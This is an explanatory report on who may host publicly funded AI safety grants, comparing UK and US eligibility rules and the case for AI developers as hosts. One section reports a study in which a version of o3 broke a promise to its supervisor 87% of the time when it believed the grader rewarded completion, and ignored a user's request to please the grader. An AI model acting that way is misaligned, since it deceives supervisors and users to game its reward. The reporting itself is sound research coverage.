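# Who may host publicly funded AI safety research: eligibility rules, and how to choose and write them

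## What a host does and what an eligibility rule decides

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems by making them act as intended, testing them for dangerous abilities and limiting their misuse. The British, Canadian and Australian governments, among others, fund this research, usually through grants. A government grant normally goes to an organisation rather than an individual scientist. This organisation, called the host, is the legal entity that signs the funding agreement, receives the money, employs the lead researcher and is accountable for the work.

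An eligibility rule is a pass-or-fail test that a funder applies to applicants before judging the quality of their proposals. These rules determine whether a company that sells AI models can receive public money to study those models' dangers, and whether a charity with no track record can compete with a large university.

### From the funder to the researcher

The UK's Alignment Project shows how funding reaches a host. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), launched the fund in July 2025 with a coalition of other governments, companies and philanthropies. It pays for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). The first round is over, and AISI thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, but the paperwork is public and covers every step from the first form to the final audit.

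The funder signs its agreement only with the host, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers to applicants. The lead applicant, the researcher who heads the project, must have an employment contract with the host for as long as the funding lasts. Most PhD students cannot be lead applicants because universities typically do not employ them. They may work on a project, but an employed member of the team must lead it. A lead applicant who moves to another university cannot take the grant along, because the move ends the agreement.

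Collaborators are people or organisations that the host pays to do part of the work but that do not sign the funding agreement. They may work elsewhere or as independent consultants. The host makes its own contracts with them, and AISI leaves it to bear the risk of choosing them. Under DSIT's template agreement, the host is the "sole recipient" of the grant and must repay money on demand, even after passing it on to others. If the department reclaims £40,000 that a consultant has already spent, the host has 30 days to repay it.

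When several organisations apply together to the Alignment Project, only the lead applicant's organisation has to be eligible as host. A drafter who wants to keep AI developers out of a study altogether therefore also needs a rule about collaborators.

Hosts also need enough cash to cover costs up front, because the department pays monthly in arrears and only for work that the host has already paid for. Suppose a one-year project starts in January and costs £50,000 a month. The host may file its January claim as late as the tenth working day of February, and the department then has 30 days from approving the claim to pay it. By the middle of March, the host can have spent £125,000 and received nothing. AISI pays in advance only in exceptional circumstances, and it checks each applicant's finances before taking the application further.

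A funder can award grants without a host. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another UK public funder, has a template agreement for research grants to individuals, with its own schedule of grant conditions (ARIA, 2024). AISI, by contrast, welcomes independent researchers but usually pairs them with an organisation that receives and manages the grant. This appeals to a department because an organisation can keep records for seven years, produce audited accounts and continue to exist after the researcher has left.

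### Three tools that look alike

Funders can act on a worry about a host in three ways, which drafters often confuse. An eligibility rule keeps an organisation out of the competition. A selection criterion is used by reviewers to judge the remaining applications. An award condition requires the chosen host to do something, such as disclose other income or protect data. The Australian Department of Finance's *The grants process* lists eligibility criteria, assessment criteria and requirements on successful grantees as separate parts of a grant's guidelines.

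The Alignment Project applied eligibility rules, selection criteria and grant conditions in that order. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required applicants to confirm an Eligibility Statement, which covered the type of organisation and its consent to background checks, before they could describe their research. Reviewers then judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver. Successful applicants received a standard agreement that set out their duties. The first two steps were similar in that AISI required a pass on all five criteria, but they involved different kinds of decision, since an official can look up a charity's registration number while judging whether an experiment is feasible takes an expert.

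Security can be an entry requirement, a factor for reviewers to weigh, or a condition of the agreement. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for a single organisation to run a machine-learning programme, used it in the first two ways. DSIT's template agreement makes it a condition.

| Tool | When it applies | Security in this form | If the host falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | Before review | ARIA listed "world-class cybersecurity" among its necessary requirements | The funder rejects the application |
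| Selection criterion | During review | ARIA's reviewers considered each applicant's plans for security, together with its governance and legal structure | The application compares badly with its rivals |
| Award condition | After signature | DSIT may act if the host changes hands in a way that raises national security concerns | The funder suspends, reduces, ends or reclaims the grant |

ARIA's entry requirement makes a poor pass-or-fail test because the call invited new teams that had yet to found an organisation, and such teams have no computer network to inspect. They can only offer a plan, which is for reviewers to judge. An eligibility rule works best when it tests a fact that exists on the day of application and that an official can check from documents. Ownership is such a fact, but it can change later, so a funder that cares about it also needs an award condition.

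Conditions also have a weakness, because a funder can enforce them only after the host has broken them. ARIA expected the technical work to take place in a secure environment, with measures against leaks of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A funder can reclaim its grant after a theft, but it cannot get the weights back. Where a breach would do lasting harm, the funder has good reason to examine the host closely before signing.

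After the entry test and before the agreement, officials carry out due diligence, checking an applicant's identity, finances and risks. The UK government's *Risks, controls and assurance* guidance requires this for every government grant, in proportion to the case. Due diligence can end an application, as an eligibility rule can, but it leaves more to the official's judgement.

### Many grants or one host

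How much the choice of host matters depends on how a programme divides its money. The Alignment Project spread its money across many projects. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The total was £27m, an average of about £450,000 a project. An earlier AISI scheme, the Challenge Fund, offered smaller grants of £50,000 to £200,000, according to AISI's *Grants* page.

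In a fund like this, a bad choice of host affects only one project in sixty. Weak security at one university does not expose the work at another, and a team with a reason to favour one company's products is only one among dozens that have no such reason. The host's role is also mostly to house work that a researcher has designed. On its first form, the Alignment Project therefore asked for little about the organisation beyond its name, country, regulator and registration number. A quick test like this is clearly useful when there are 800 applications to sort.

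ARIA's call was for the other kind of programme, with £18m for one organisation to run a whole research agenda. Such a host does much more than administer a grant. It hires the scientists, decides which lines of research to drop, holds the resulting models and settles who may use them. If it fails, the funder has no other host to fall back on. ARIA gave a further reason for its strictness: the technology could matter worldwide if it worked, and poor security or risk management could harm people outside the project. Its application form reflected this. Applicants had up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for questions about the organisation, such as its legal form, its board and its future income. (It later cancelled this part of the programme in what ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page calls a "strategic pivot".)

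A single-host programme does not necessarily need more eligibility rules. A funder with a handful of serious candidates can interview each one and read their draft constitutions, which a fund with 800 applicants cannot do. A crude rule also does more harm here, since the one organisation it excludes may have been the best available. A firm bar is most justified where the funder doubts that any interview or contract would reveal or fix the problem.

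### The kinds of host

Companies range from start-ups to frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable AI models. Universities host both individual grants and large programmes. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) reported that AI labs at Oxford and University College London shared £60m in June 2026. A government institute, such as AISI, is a research body inside a department or agency. National laboratories also do research for the state, but a contractor may run them. In the United States, many are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which work under special independence rules. An independent non-profit has no parent company or university. One example is LawZero, founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which won one of the Alignment Project's 60 grants. An affiliated non-profit has its own board and legal identity but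 shares money, staff or a brand with a company or university.

### Four demands on a host

A funder wants a host to have four things: access to models, computing power and talent; independence from the makers of the products it studies; security; and accountability for public money. Hosts seldom have all four, so no kind of host is plainly the best.

Access determines which experiments are possible. A mathematician can work on a theory of alignment with little equipment, but a team that wants to examine an unreleased model needs its developer's permission, a lot of computing power and engineers whom AI companies also want to hire. The Alignment Project provided its grantees with cloud computing for experiments "beyond typical academic reach". AISI advertises priority access to leading models when recruiting staff, and it has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

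The companies that can supply access also have a stake in the findings. In October 2026 the UK government put £100m into a new AI biosecurity lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic added up to £200m in credits and model access (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). If the lab studies these companies' models, it will depend on them for credits and access, even though it is a public body. The Alignment Project has a milder form of the problem, since OpenAI gave £5.6m of the project's £27m.

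A host has an organisational conflict of interest when the host itself, not just one of its researchers, stands to gain or lose from the research findings. Choosing a different kind of host removes only some of these conflicts. A university, for example, may take money from an AI company even though it has no AI model of its own to sell. DSIT's agreement addresses part of this problem through award conditions. The host must maintain procedures for managing conflicts of interest and must report any outside contribution to the funded work before accepting it. DSIT can refuse to allow the contribution.

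Security covers theft, leaks and foreign interference. How much a host needs depends on what it holds. A team that publishes proofs has little to steal, but a team with a copy of a frontier developer's weights, or with detailed results on how a model could help someone make a weapon, needs strong protection. Security can also reduce independence, because a developer may refuse to let its weights leave its premises, and outside researchers then have to work there on the developer's terms.

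Accountability means that the government can find out where the money went and recover it if the host misused it. Under the UK government's *Grant Agreements* standard (September 2026), every general grant agreement should define eligible spending and provide for audit, breach and the recovery of debts. A named individual at the recipient organisation must be accountable for the grant. DSIT's version adds a yearly independent assurance of how the host used the money, and auditors may return for up to seven years after the agreement ends. A long-established university already has the finance office to handle this. A non-profit founded a few months ago may have no audited accounts, even if it also has no ties to any AI company.

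## Who may host under current programmes

AISI opened three grant schemes in 2024 and 2025, each with a different host rule. A small British company that sells software for testing AI models could have led a project in the 2024 scheme. Such a company was not listed as eligible in March 2025, but by July 2025 it could apply again, on different terms from a university. All three schemes have closed, so their rules show only recent practice. The general rules of the large public research funders remain in force, and AISI relied on them when it wrote its own.

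### AISI's first two schemes

The Systemic AI Safety Grants, launched in 2024, paid for research on how society can withstand the risks of AI in areas such as health, education and critical infrastructure. AISI ran the scheme with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which mostly funds universities, and Innovate UK, which mostly funds businesses. Both are part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for the country's research councils.

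The host rule combined the two funders' usual practices. According to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a set of answers to applicants, a project lead had to work either for a UK organisation already registered as eligible for UKRI funding or for a non-academic organisation that could lawfully receive a UK government subsidy. The subsidy route was open to businesses, but organisations using it also had to offer "an innovation or research environment of international standing". An official can check whether a company may receive a subsidy, but international standing is a matter of opinion, and a three-person start-up would have struggled to know beforehand whether it qualified. A requirement like this works better as a selection criterion than as an eligibility rule.

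Foreign organisations could join a project but not host it. They could receive up to 30% of the grant, which the UK host passed on after making its own checks. If the British lead stepped down, an overseas co-lead could not take over.

Because the programme combined two funders' rules, the UK lead of a project with overseas co-leads had to be eligible for EPSRC money. The research councils do not usually fund businesses, so a company that could have hosted an all-British project may have been unable to host the same project with a co-lead in Canada. AISI did not mention this in its answers to applicants. It eventually awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

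The Challenge Fund kept the £200,000 ceiling but dropped the requirement for a British host. AISI opened it in March 2025 to researchers at academic institutions and non-profits in any country, and the UK government gave the programme's total as £5m. AISI left companies off the list of eligible applicants but did not explicitly exclude them in its public summary.

The official advertisement made this worse. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts, listed the fund as suitable for small and medium-sized enterprises and unsuitable for voluntary, community and social enterprises, which is nearly the opposite of AISI's rule. Officials were probably fitting a grant into a form designed for buying goods and services. A company that trusted the advertisement could have wasted days on an application, and a charity could have passed over a fund that was open to it. A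 drafter can prevent both mistakes by stating exclusions outright ("companies may not apply as hosts") and checking every advertisement against the rule.

### The Alignment Project's definitions

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025, two days before the Challenge Fund closed. It raised the usual maximum grant to £1m and admitted companies again. In their Eligibility Statement, applicants had to confirm that their organisation belonged to one of three categories, which AISI defined as follows:

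- An academic institution is one that can receive money from the research funding agency of its own country. AISI's examples were the research councils in the UK, the National Science Foundation (NSF) or National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the United States, and the European Research Council in the EU.
- A relevant non-profit is a legal entity "operated for a collective, public or social benefit" and registered as such in its own country. In the UK this can mean registration as a charity, and in the United States it can mean 501(c)(3) status, the tax category for charities.
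- A relevant for-profit is an organisation that is "primarily a commercial entity". It had to accept additional terms set by the project's funders.

The academic definition saved AISI a lot of work. Applications came from 42 countries, and no official can know what counts as a proper university in all of them. Officials only have to look up what each country's own funding agency has already decided.

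The drawback of AISI's definition is that funding agencies support many organisations that few people would call academic. UKRI's list of eligible bodies, updated in October 2026, includes the National Trust, the Royal Shakespeare Company and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The American example, NIH, is a bigger problem. It funds medical research and accepts companies in all its programmes unless a statute excludes them, according to its *18.2 Eligibility* (2024). Read literally, AISI's definition therefore counts an American AI company as an academic institution.

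AISI surely did not intend this, and the separate for-profit category would settle the matter in practice. But the categories led to different kinds of funding on different terms, so an overlap between them could start a dispute. One extra sentence would remove the overlap: a primarily commercial organisation counts as for-profit even if it also meets another definition.

The non-profit definition is easy to check because it depends on registration, but it does not cover who founded or funds the organisation or who appoints its board. A non-profit affiliate set up by an AI company would meet it as easily as an independent charity. A funder that wants hosts to be independent of AI companies has to test for that separately.

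AISI's application form had a similar weakness. It asked for the applicant's "entity type", such as limited company, and AISI told applicants that this answer would show whether they were for-profit. But AISI also told university researchers to choose "limited" or "non-limited" company, depending on how their university was registered, so a university and a software firm could give the same answer. The form's questions about the organisation's regulator and registration number would have helped officials tell them apart, but asking directly whether the applicant was for-profit would have been simpler.

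### What the Alignment Project offered companies

Only some of the project's funders accepted companies, and AISI did not name those funders in its answers to applicants. University spin-offs were also eligible. Universities and non-profits typically received grants, while companies might receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the company. Companies could also face extra background checks, and a British subsidy limit of £315,000 could rule some of them out.

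A company could therefore meet the definition of an eligible host and still find that none of the funders interested in its research could fund it. Any fund with several backers carries this risk. If only three of a dozen funders can support companies, applicants should know which three before they start writing a proposal.

Equity funding also suits some companies much better than others. A start-up that hopes to sell a tool for monitoring AI systems may welcome an investor, but a small firm that wants only to publish its findings has little to offer investors. For a frontier developer, an investment of £1m would be too small to matter.

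The scheme's public description was less precise than its formal definitions. AISI's *How to apply* described eligible applicants as researchers at "any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team worldwide". A multinational is not a start-up, so a large AI developer would have been eligible under the formal statement but apparently not under the website's wording. The formal statement should take priority because applicants had to confirm it, but using the same wording in both places would have avoided the discrepancy.

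AISI checked eligibility twice. Shortlisted applicants had to confirm with their full application, about five weeks after the first deadline, that nothing affecting their eligibility had changed. This precaution takes little effort and is useful in a field where organisations often restructure or find new backers.

A host could submit any number of applications, as long as the projects were distinct. The 466 institutions that applied submitted about 800 applications, fewer than two each on average, so a few big universities cannot have supplied most of them.

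The winners were less spread out than the applicants. The 60 projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February 2026. When AISI announced the awards, it described three projects in detail. Their leaders worked at Stanford, at Yale and MIT, and at the non-profit LawZero. None worked at a company, but three projects are weak evidence about the other 57.

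### The second round that did not open

In the same February announcement, the UK government promised a second round would open in summer 2026. That round did not open, so there are no second-round host rules to compare with the first.

AISI expects to run further "academic grant programs", according to the scheme's website, *The Alignment Project*. If AISI means "academic" strictly, its next scheme will resemble the Challenge Fund more than the Alignment Project and will again exclude companies. But it may be using the phrase loosely to mean research grants. A company or charity planning to apply should wait for the eligibility statement before spending money on a proposal.

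### UKRI's general rule

UKRI distributes most British public research funding outside AISI. Its *Organisational eligibility*, updated in August 2026, divides hosts into two classes. Organisations with standard eligibility can apply to any UKRI call whose criteria they meet, while those with non-standard eligibility can apply only to calls that admit their type.

Six kinds of organisation can have standard eligibility: universities and other higher education providers, independent research organisations, public sector research establishments, UKRI's own institutes, NHS bodies, and Catapults (a network of technology centres). They must be UK-based, UK-owned and not-for-profit. UKRI also requires evidence that they can lead and manage research independently, are financially sound, and have policies against fraud, bribery and bullying. It reassesses them every five years.

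UKRI defines independent research organisations as standalone bodies "not affiliated with or funded by" a higher education provider, so "independent" here means independent of universities. The definition does not mention funding from companies. A British non-profit institute that took most of its income from an AI developer could therefore satisfy this part of the test. Borrowing the term for a new rule will not keep research free of industry influence.

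UKRI's October 2026 list of approved independent research organisations includes the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and two organisations that study policy, Chatham House and RAND Europe. No organisation on the list works mainly on AI safety, partly because the field is young. UKRI suggests three years of audited accounts as proof of financial health, and it looks for successful earlier research funding or a positive impact on UK research. A charity founded last year cannot provide three years of accounts, and it usually cannot show earlier funding or impact either.

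Other new research bodies have met the same obstacle. An open letter asked UKRI for easier terms (Asaf, *UKRI urged to loosen funding rules for new research bodies*). UKRI replied that it must give taxpayers assurance and value for money, but that it had already modernised its eligibility process and was considering what more it could do. In a written answer to Parliament in February 2026, the AI minister confirmed that applicants must still show an independent capability to lead and manage research (Narayan, *UK Research and Innovation*).

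Newer organisations can also apply through non-standard eligibility, which covers charities, non-governmental organisations, government departments and social enterprises, among others. They can apply for funding first and go through the checks only if they win. UKRI adjusts the checks to the size of the grant, with one set of questions for up to £20,000, a longer set for up to £200,000 and the most detailed set for anything larger. An award of £450,000, the Alignment Project's average, would need the most detailed set.

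UKRI's practice of checking hosts after choosing projects is sensible for small organisations, because most applicants to a competitive fund are rejected and never have to assemble the paperwork. The funder, however, may choose a project and then discover that its host cannot pass the checks. That risk seems reasonable for a fund with many small grants, which can move to the next project on its list. A funder choosing one host for a large programme would do better to check first.

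UKRI says that businesses are "not usually eligible" for research council funding unless a particular call admits them. But Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Discovery* competition, which is not a safety programme, allows businesses to lead applications, as well as research organisations and charities. Each organisation can lead only one application, and subcontractors must be in the UK and can receive no more than 30% of project costs.

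UKRI thus treats companies as ordinary hosts in one part of its work and as exceptions in another. AI safety research spans both parts. A proof about how learning algorithms behave looks like work for a research council, and a tool that detects when a chatbot is deceiving its user looks like a product. The Systemic AI Safety Grants therefore needed a two-part rule.

### The National Science Foundation

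The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most fields outside medicine, classes applicants as eligible, possibly eligible or ineligible. Under *Chapter I* of its guide for applicants, the eligible organisations are accredited American universities and colleges, American non-profits directly associated with research or education, and federally recognised tribes. Individual calls may narrow this list.

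Companies fall into the middle group. They must be US-based, with strong scientific or educational capabilities. The NSF may fund a company's unsolicited proposal if the project is of special national concern, if special resources are available for it, or if it is especially meritorious. A frontier developer could make a fair case on the first two grounds, since the dangers of its models concern the whole country and outsiders cannot examine those models without its help. The NSF particularly welcomes joint projects between companies and universities.

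This approach gives officials much more discretion than a list of legal forms does. The NSF can admit an unusually well-placed company without admitting all companies. But applicants cannot tell from the rule whether they qualify, and may need to ask before they write a proposal. A fund expecting hundreds of company applications could not use this approach.

Government bodies have fewer opportunities to host grants in the American system than in the British one. UKRI gives public research establishments standard eligibility, but the NSF does not normally support researchers at federal agencies or FFRDCs, which are government-funded laboratories run by contractors. It makes exceptions for unusual projects, but applicants must get an official's agreement beforehand. A government scientist who also holds a faculty post can apply through the university.

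AISI also gets an odd result by borrowing the two countries' rules. A British defence laboratory counts as an academic institution for the Alignment Project because it is on UKRI's list, while an American national laboratory that tried to qualify through the NSF would be relying on an exception.

Individuals without an employer or other affiliation cannot receive NSF funding directly, apart from applicants for its postdoctoral fellowships. The NSF excludes them because anyone who receives federal money must show that they can comply with the government's rules on administration, costs and audits. It advises unaffiliated researchers to find an organisation that can do so, whereas AISI usually found one for them.

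The NSF rarely funds foreign organisations directly. A US applicant who wants to pay a foreign partner must explain what the partner offers that American researchers cannot, why the partner's own country cannot pay, and how the arrangement benefits American research. AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants instead capped the foreign share of funding at 30%. The cap was easier to apply and required no written justification, but it would have blocked a project in which the best laboratory was abroad and needed half the money.

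Anyone copying the NSF's wording should check for a newer edition of its guide. The NSF postponed the 2026 edition and kept the 2024 one in force with a supplement (Health Research, Inc., *NSF Policy Notice*, 2026). *PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 1* changed the wording on tribes. The NSF then consulted on a further revision until 24 August 2026 (University of Michigan, *NSF releases request for information regarding Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures*).

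### The rules side by side

The table covers British and American civilian funders. It omits Horizon Europe, US defence agencies, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's own research programme, and national schemes in Singapore, India, Australia, Japan, South Korea and China. Canada and Australia did help to fund the Alignment Project, which the Canadian research organisation CIFAR advertised in Canada in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025). Canadian and Australian researchers applied to the project under AISI's definitions.

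| Programme and year | Sum | Who may host | Who may not host | Where the host must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Systemic AI Safety Grants (2024) | 20 grants of up to £200,000 | UKRI-eligible organisations; businesses and other non-academic bodies that may receive UK subsidies | Overseas organisations; people without an employer | UK |
| AISI, Challenge Fund (2025) | £5m, in grants of £50,000 to £200,000 | Academic institutions and non-profits | Companies, which AISI left off the list | Any country |
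| AISI, Alignment Project (2025) | Over £27m, in grants usually of £50,000 to £1m | Academic institutions and non-profits; companies, if a funder accepts them | No type of organisation barred outright | Any country |
| UKRI, standard eligibility (2026) | Depends on the call | Universities, independent research organisations, public research establishments, UKRI institutes, Catapults, NHS bodies | For-profit and foreign-owned organisations | UK, with rare exceptions |
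| UKRI, non-standard eligibility (2026) | Depends on the call | Charities, government departments, social enterprises and others, in calls that admit them | Businesses, unless the call admits them | Usually the UK |
| NSF, general rule (2024 edition) | Depends on the call | Universities, research and education non-profits, tribes; companies in some cases | Unaffiliated individuals; federal agencies and FFRDCs, with exceptions | US, with rare exceptions |

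Universities can host under every rule in the table. The notable exception among recent British programmes is ARIA's call for a single host, which barred them. Universities' advantage is mostly that they face less paperwork. A university that has passed UKRI's checks can enter successive calls for five years, while a young charity may have to answer a new, longer set of questions each time it seeks a larger grant.

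A drafter can learn very little from this preference about who does the best AI safety research. UKRI and the NSF wrote their rules for all of science, mainly to check that an organisation can look after public money. AISI then adopted the UKRI list for one scheme and the idea of national eligibility for another. A new fund that does the same will get hosts with sound accounts. It will also make many museums and hospitals eligible that have no interest in applying, and it may exclude a two-year-old non-profit with some of the best researchers in the field.

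Funders are much less consistent about companies. AISI first admitted companies that could receive a subsidy, then left them out, and later admitted them with separate funding. The NSF decides case by case, and NIH routinely accepts them. Funders seldom publish reasons for these rules, so it is hard to tell whether an exclusion was deliberate or carried over from earlier rules. If a drafter objects that companies have a stake in the results, subsidy law is the wrong test, because a company with a strong conflict of interest can still be entitled to a subsidy. AISI's use of investment makes more sense if the objection is that public money should not add to private profits, since the investor shares in any gain.

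Companies that cannot host may still take part in the work. In the Systemic AI Safety Grants, industry researchers could join as paid subcontractors or as project partners, who were generally expected to contribute money or help and not to claim funding. As a partner, a company could still influence a study without the duties that come with signing the agreement.

None of the rules in the table treats frontier developers separately from other companies. A company that trains the most capable models falls into the same category as a five-person firm that checks those models for faults, so the rules either let both apply or exclude both. On its face, the Alignment Project's for-profit category was broad enough to include even the AI companies that helped pay for the fund.

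Existing definitions are little use to a funder that wants to separate developers of advanced AI models from other businesses. UKRI defines a "large" business as one with at least 250 staff and a turnover above £50m. That would include the biggest AI developers, but also supermarkets and car makers, and it would exclude a new laboratory with 100 employees, billions in investment and almost no sales. A workable definition must refer to what a company does, such as training models above a stated level of capability or computing power, and must cover its subsidiaries.

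## Companies as hosts

Companies that apply to host AI safety research are of at least three kinds. Frontier developers train the models that much of the research is about. Other large firms, such as cloud suppliers and consultancies, mostly sell those models or build on them. Small safety companies specialize in testing models or studying their dangers. Most objections to company hosts are about developers and apply only partly to the other two kinds.

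### What developers can offer

Developers have unreleased models, records of how they trained them, a lot of computing power, and staff who know these well. A reputation for safety helps them attract such staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because of some responsible practice.

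A study of OpenAI's o3 model shows what this access makes possible. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether training teaches a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, at the expense of users. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models. Researchers can seldom tell by watching the model, because a good grader rewards what users want. A model that follows the grader therefore usually behaves just like one that follows the user.

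The researchers therefore gave copies of the model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task and had it promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to complete the task. A large difference between the copies' behaviour meant that beliefs about the grader were driving it.

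An early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version from the same training run, the figures were 87% and 9%, which widened the gap from 16 percentage points to 78.

The team also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, on four versions from the run. They retrained 36 models for each version, 144 in all. The grader's influence generally grew during training. The growth was clear on two of the four main coding tests but smaller or uncertain on the others, and the researchers do not know why.

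Højmark and colleagues needed half-trained versions of o3 without safety training, and permission to retrain them, so OpenAI's customers could not have done this work. The researchers also applied the same method to two models whose weights anyone can download. A university could have done that part alone, but it could not have learned how the tendency developed during a commercial training run.

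The study is good evidence that some questions need a developer's help, but much weaker evidence that a developer should host the research, since Apollo could have signed a grant agreement while OpenAI supplied the models. The case for a developer as host is stronger when its own staff have to do most of the work, either because the company will not let outsiders access its weights or because outsiders would need months to learn its training software.

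### Would a developer report bad news?

A developer that studies its own models gains if they turn out to be safe. It can get a favourable result without falsifying anything, by picking an easy test, dropping a project that is going badly, or describing an ambiguous finding positively. Research on sponsorship bias in other fields gives a funder reason to take this risk seriously.

Anthropic's risk reports show how the bias might look in practice. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and, in its summary, had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, but only because other evidence had since appeared.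 The miscount may well have been accidental, but an outside reader had to report it.

Anthropic's August report came in a public and a private version. The public one was more reassuring about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, though both accounts were defensible. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

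Developers sometimes publish results that embarrass them. OpenAI staff reported that a late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. But outsiders cannot count the studies that a company stopped or never wrote up, so such examples do not show how often companies are candid. A funder can reduce the problem by agreeing the questions and tests before the work starts and requiring a report whatever the result. This works less well where the developer has a legitimate reason to keep details secret.

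Another objection is that a developer will use publicly funded findings to improve its products, and it probably will. In one of the o3 team's examples, a user asked for an odd number and the model ignored the request because it believed the grader wanted an even one. Customers as well as safety researchers would welcome a fix. The public loses little if every other developer can use the fix too. Amodei argues that published safety techniques spread through the industry this way, and a duty to publish would require a developer to share its findings, which his argument depends on.

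### Would the developer have done the work anyway?

Additionality is the extent to which a grant buys work that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose a developer has budgeted £1m for a safety project on detecting deception, and a government grant then covers the project. If the developer spends the freed £1m on more safety research, the public gains that research rather than the project it chose to fund. It gains no extra research if the developer spends the money on marketing.

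This is a serious worry because public grants are small compared with what a large AI developer can raise. OpenAI's £5.6m gift to the Alignment Project was about 12 times the fund's average grant of £450,000. The company raised $6.6bn in a single funding round in late 2024, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. That is roughly 5,000 times the fund's usual maximum grant of £1m and about 200 times the whole fund. A developer of this size can pay for any project the Alignment Project would have funded.

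Developers' existing spending on safety is harder to establish. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but he gave no figure. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through. An official relying on a grant application is unlikely to learn more than METR did, and without a baseline would struggle to tell whether the safety work a developer promises is extra.

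This objection does not apply to work that a developer has little commercial reason to do, such as maintaining free tools for outside researchers, testing whether a safety method works on a rival's models, or assigning engineers to help a university team. A grant could fund something the company would not otherwise do. It would give the funder little leverage, though, because a company that dislikes the conditions can easily do without £1m.

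### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A funder can get some of a developer's advantages without making the developer the host. An independent body receives the money and is accountable for the work, while the developer provides access. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is a detailed example of this arrangement, although it was not government-funded.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model, according to METR's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating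 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

METR neither asked nor got to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although Brinsa reported that the access METR received exceeded its expectations. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models, and used them mostly for data analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the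 estimate to 1.4.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

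Readers cannot check most of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

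The public still learned more than Anthropic had told it. Instead of "not yet by a factor of 2", it got an outside estimate of about two, with a range and a list of what was missing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also included the unwelcome judgement that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

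Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a problem for any funder that relies on a duty to publish. The details that would let others check a result about AI development are often the ones that would help a competitor. A developer acting as host would have the same reason to withhold them, and there might be no outside body to reveal this. This is a good argument for keeping the host separate from the developer.

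Separation did not make METR fully independent, however. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and then declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These weaknesses come from the arrangement as much as from METR, and a university that needed the same data would face the same pressure.

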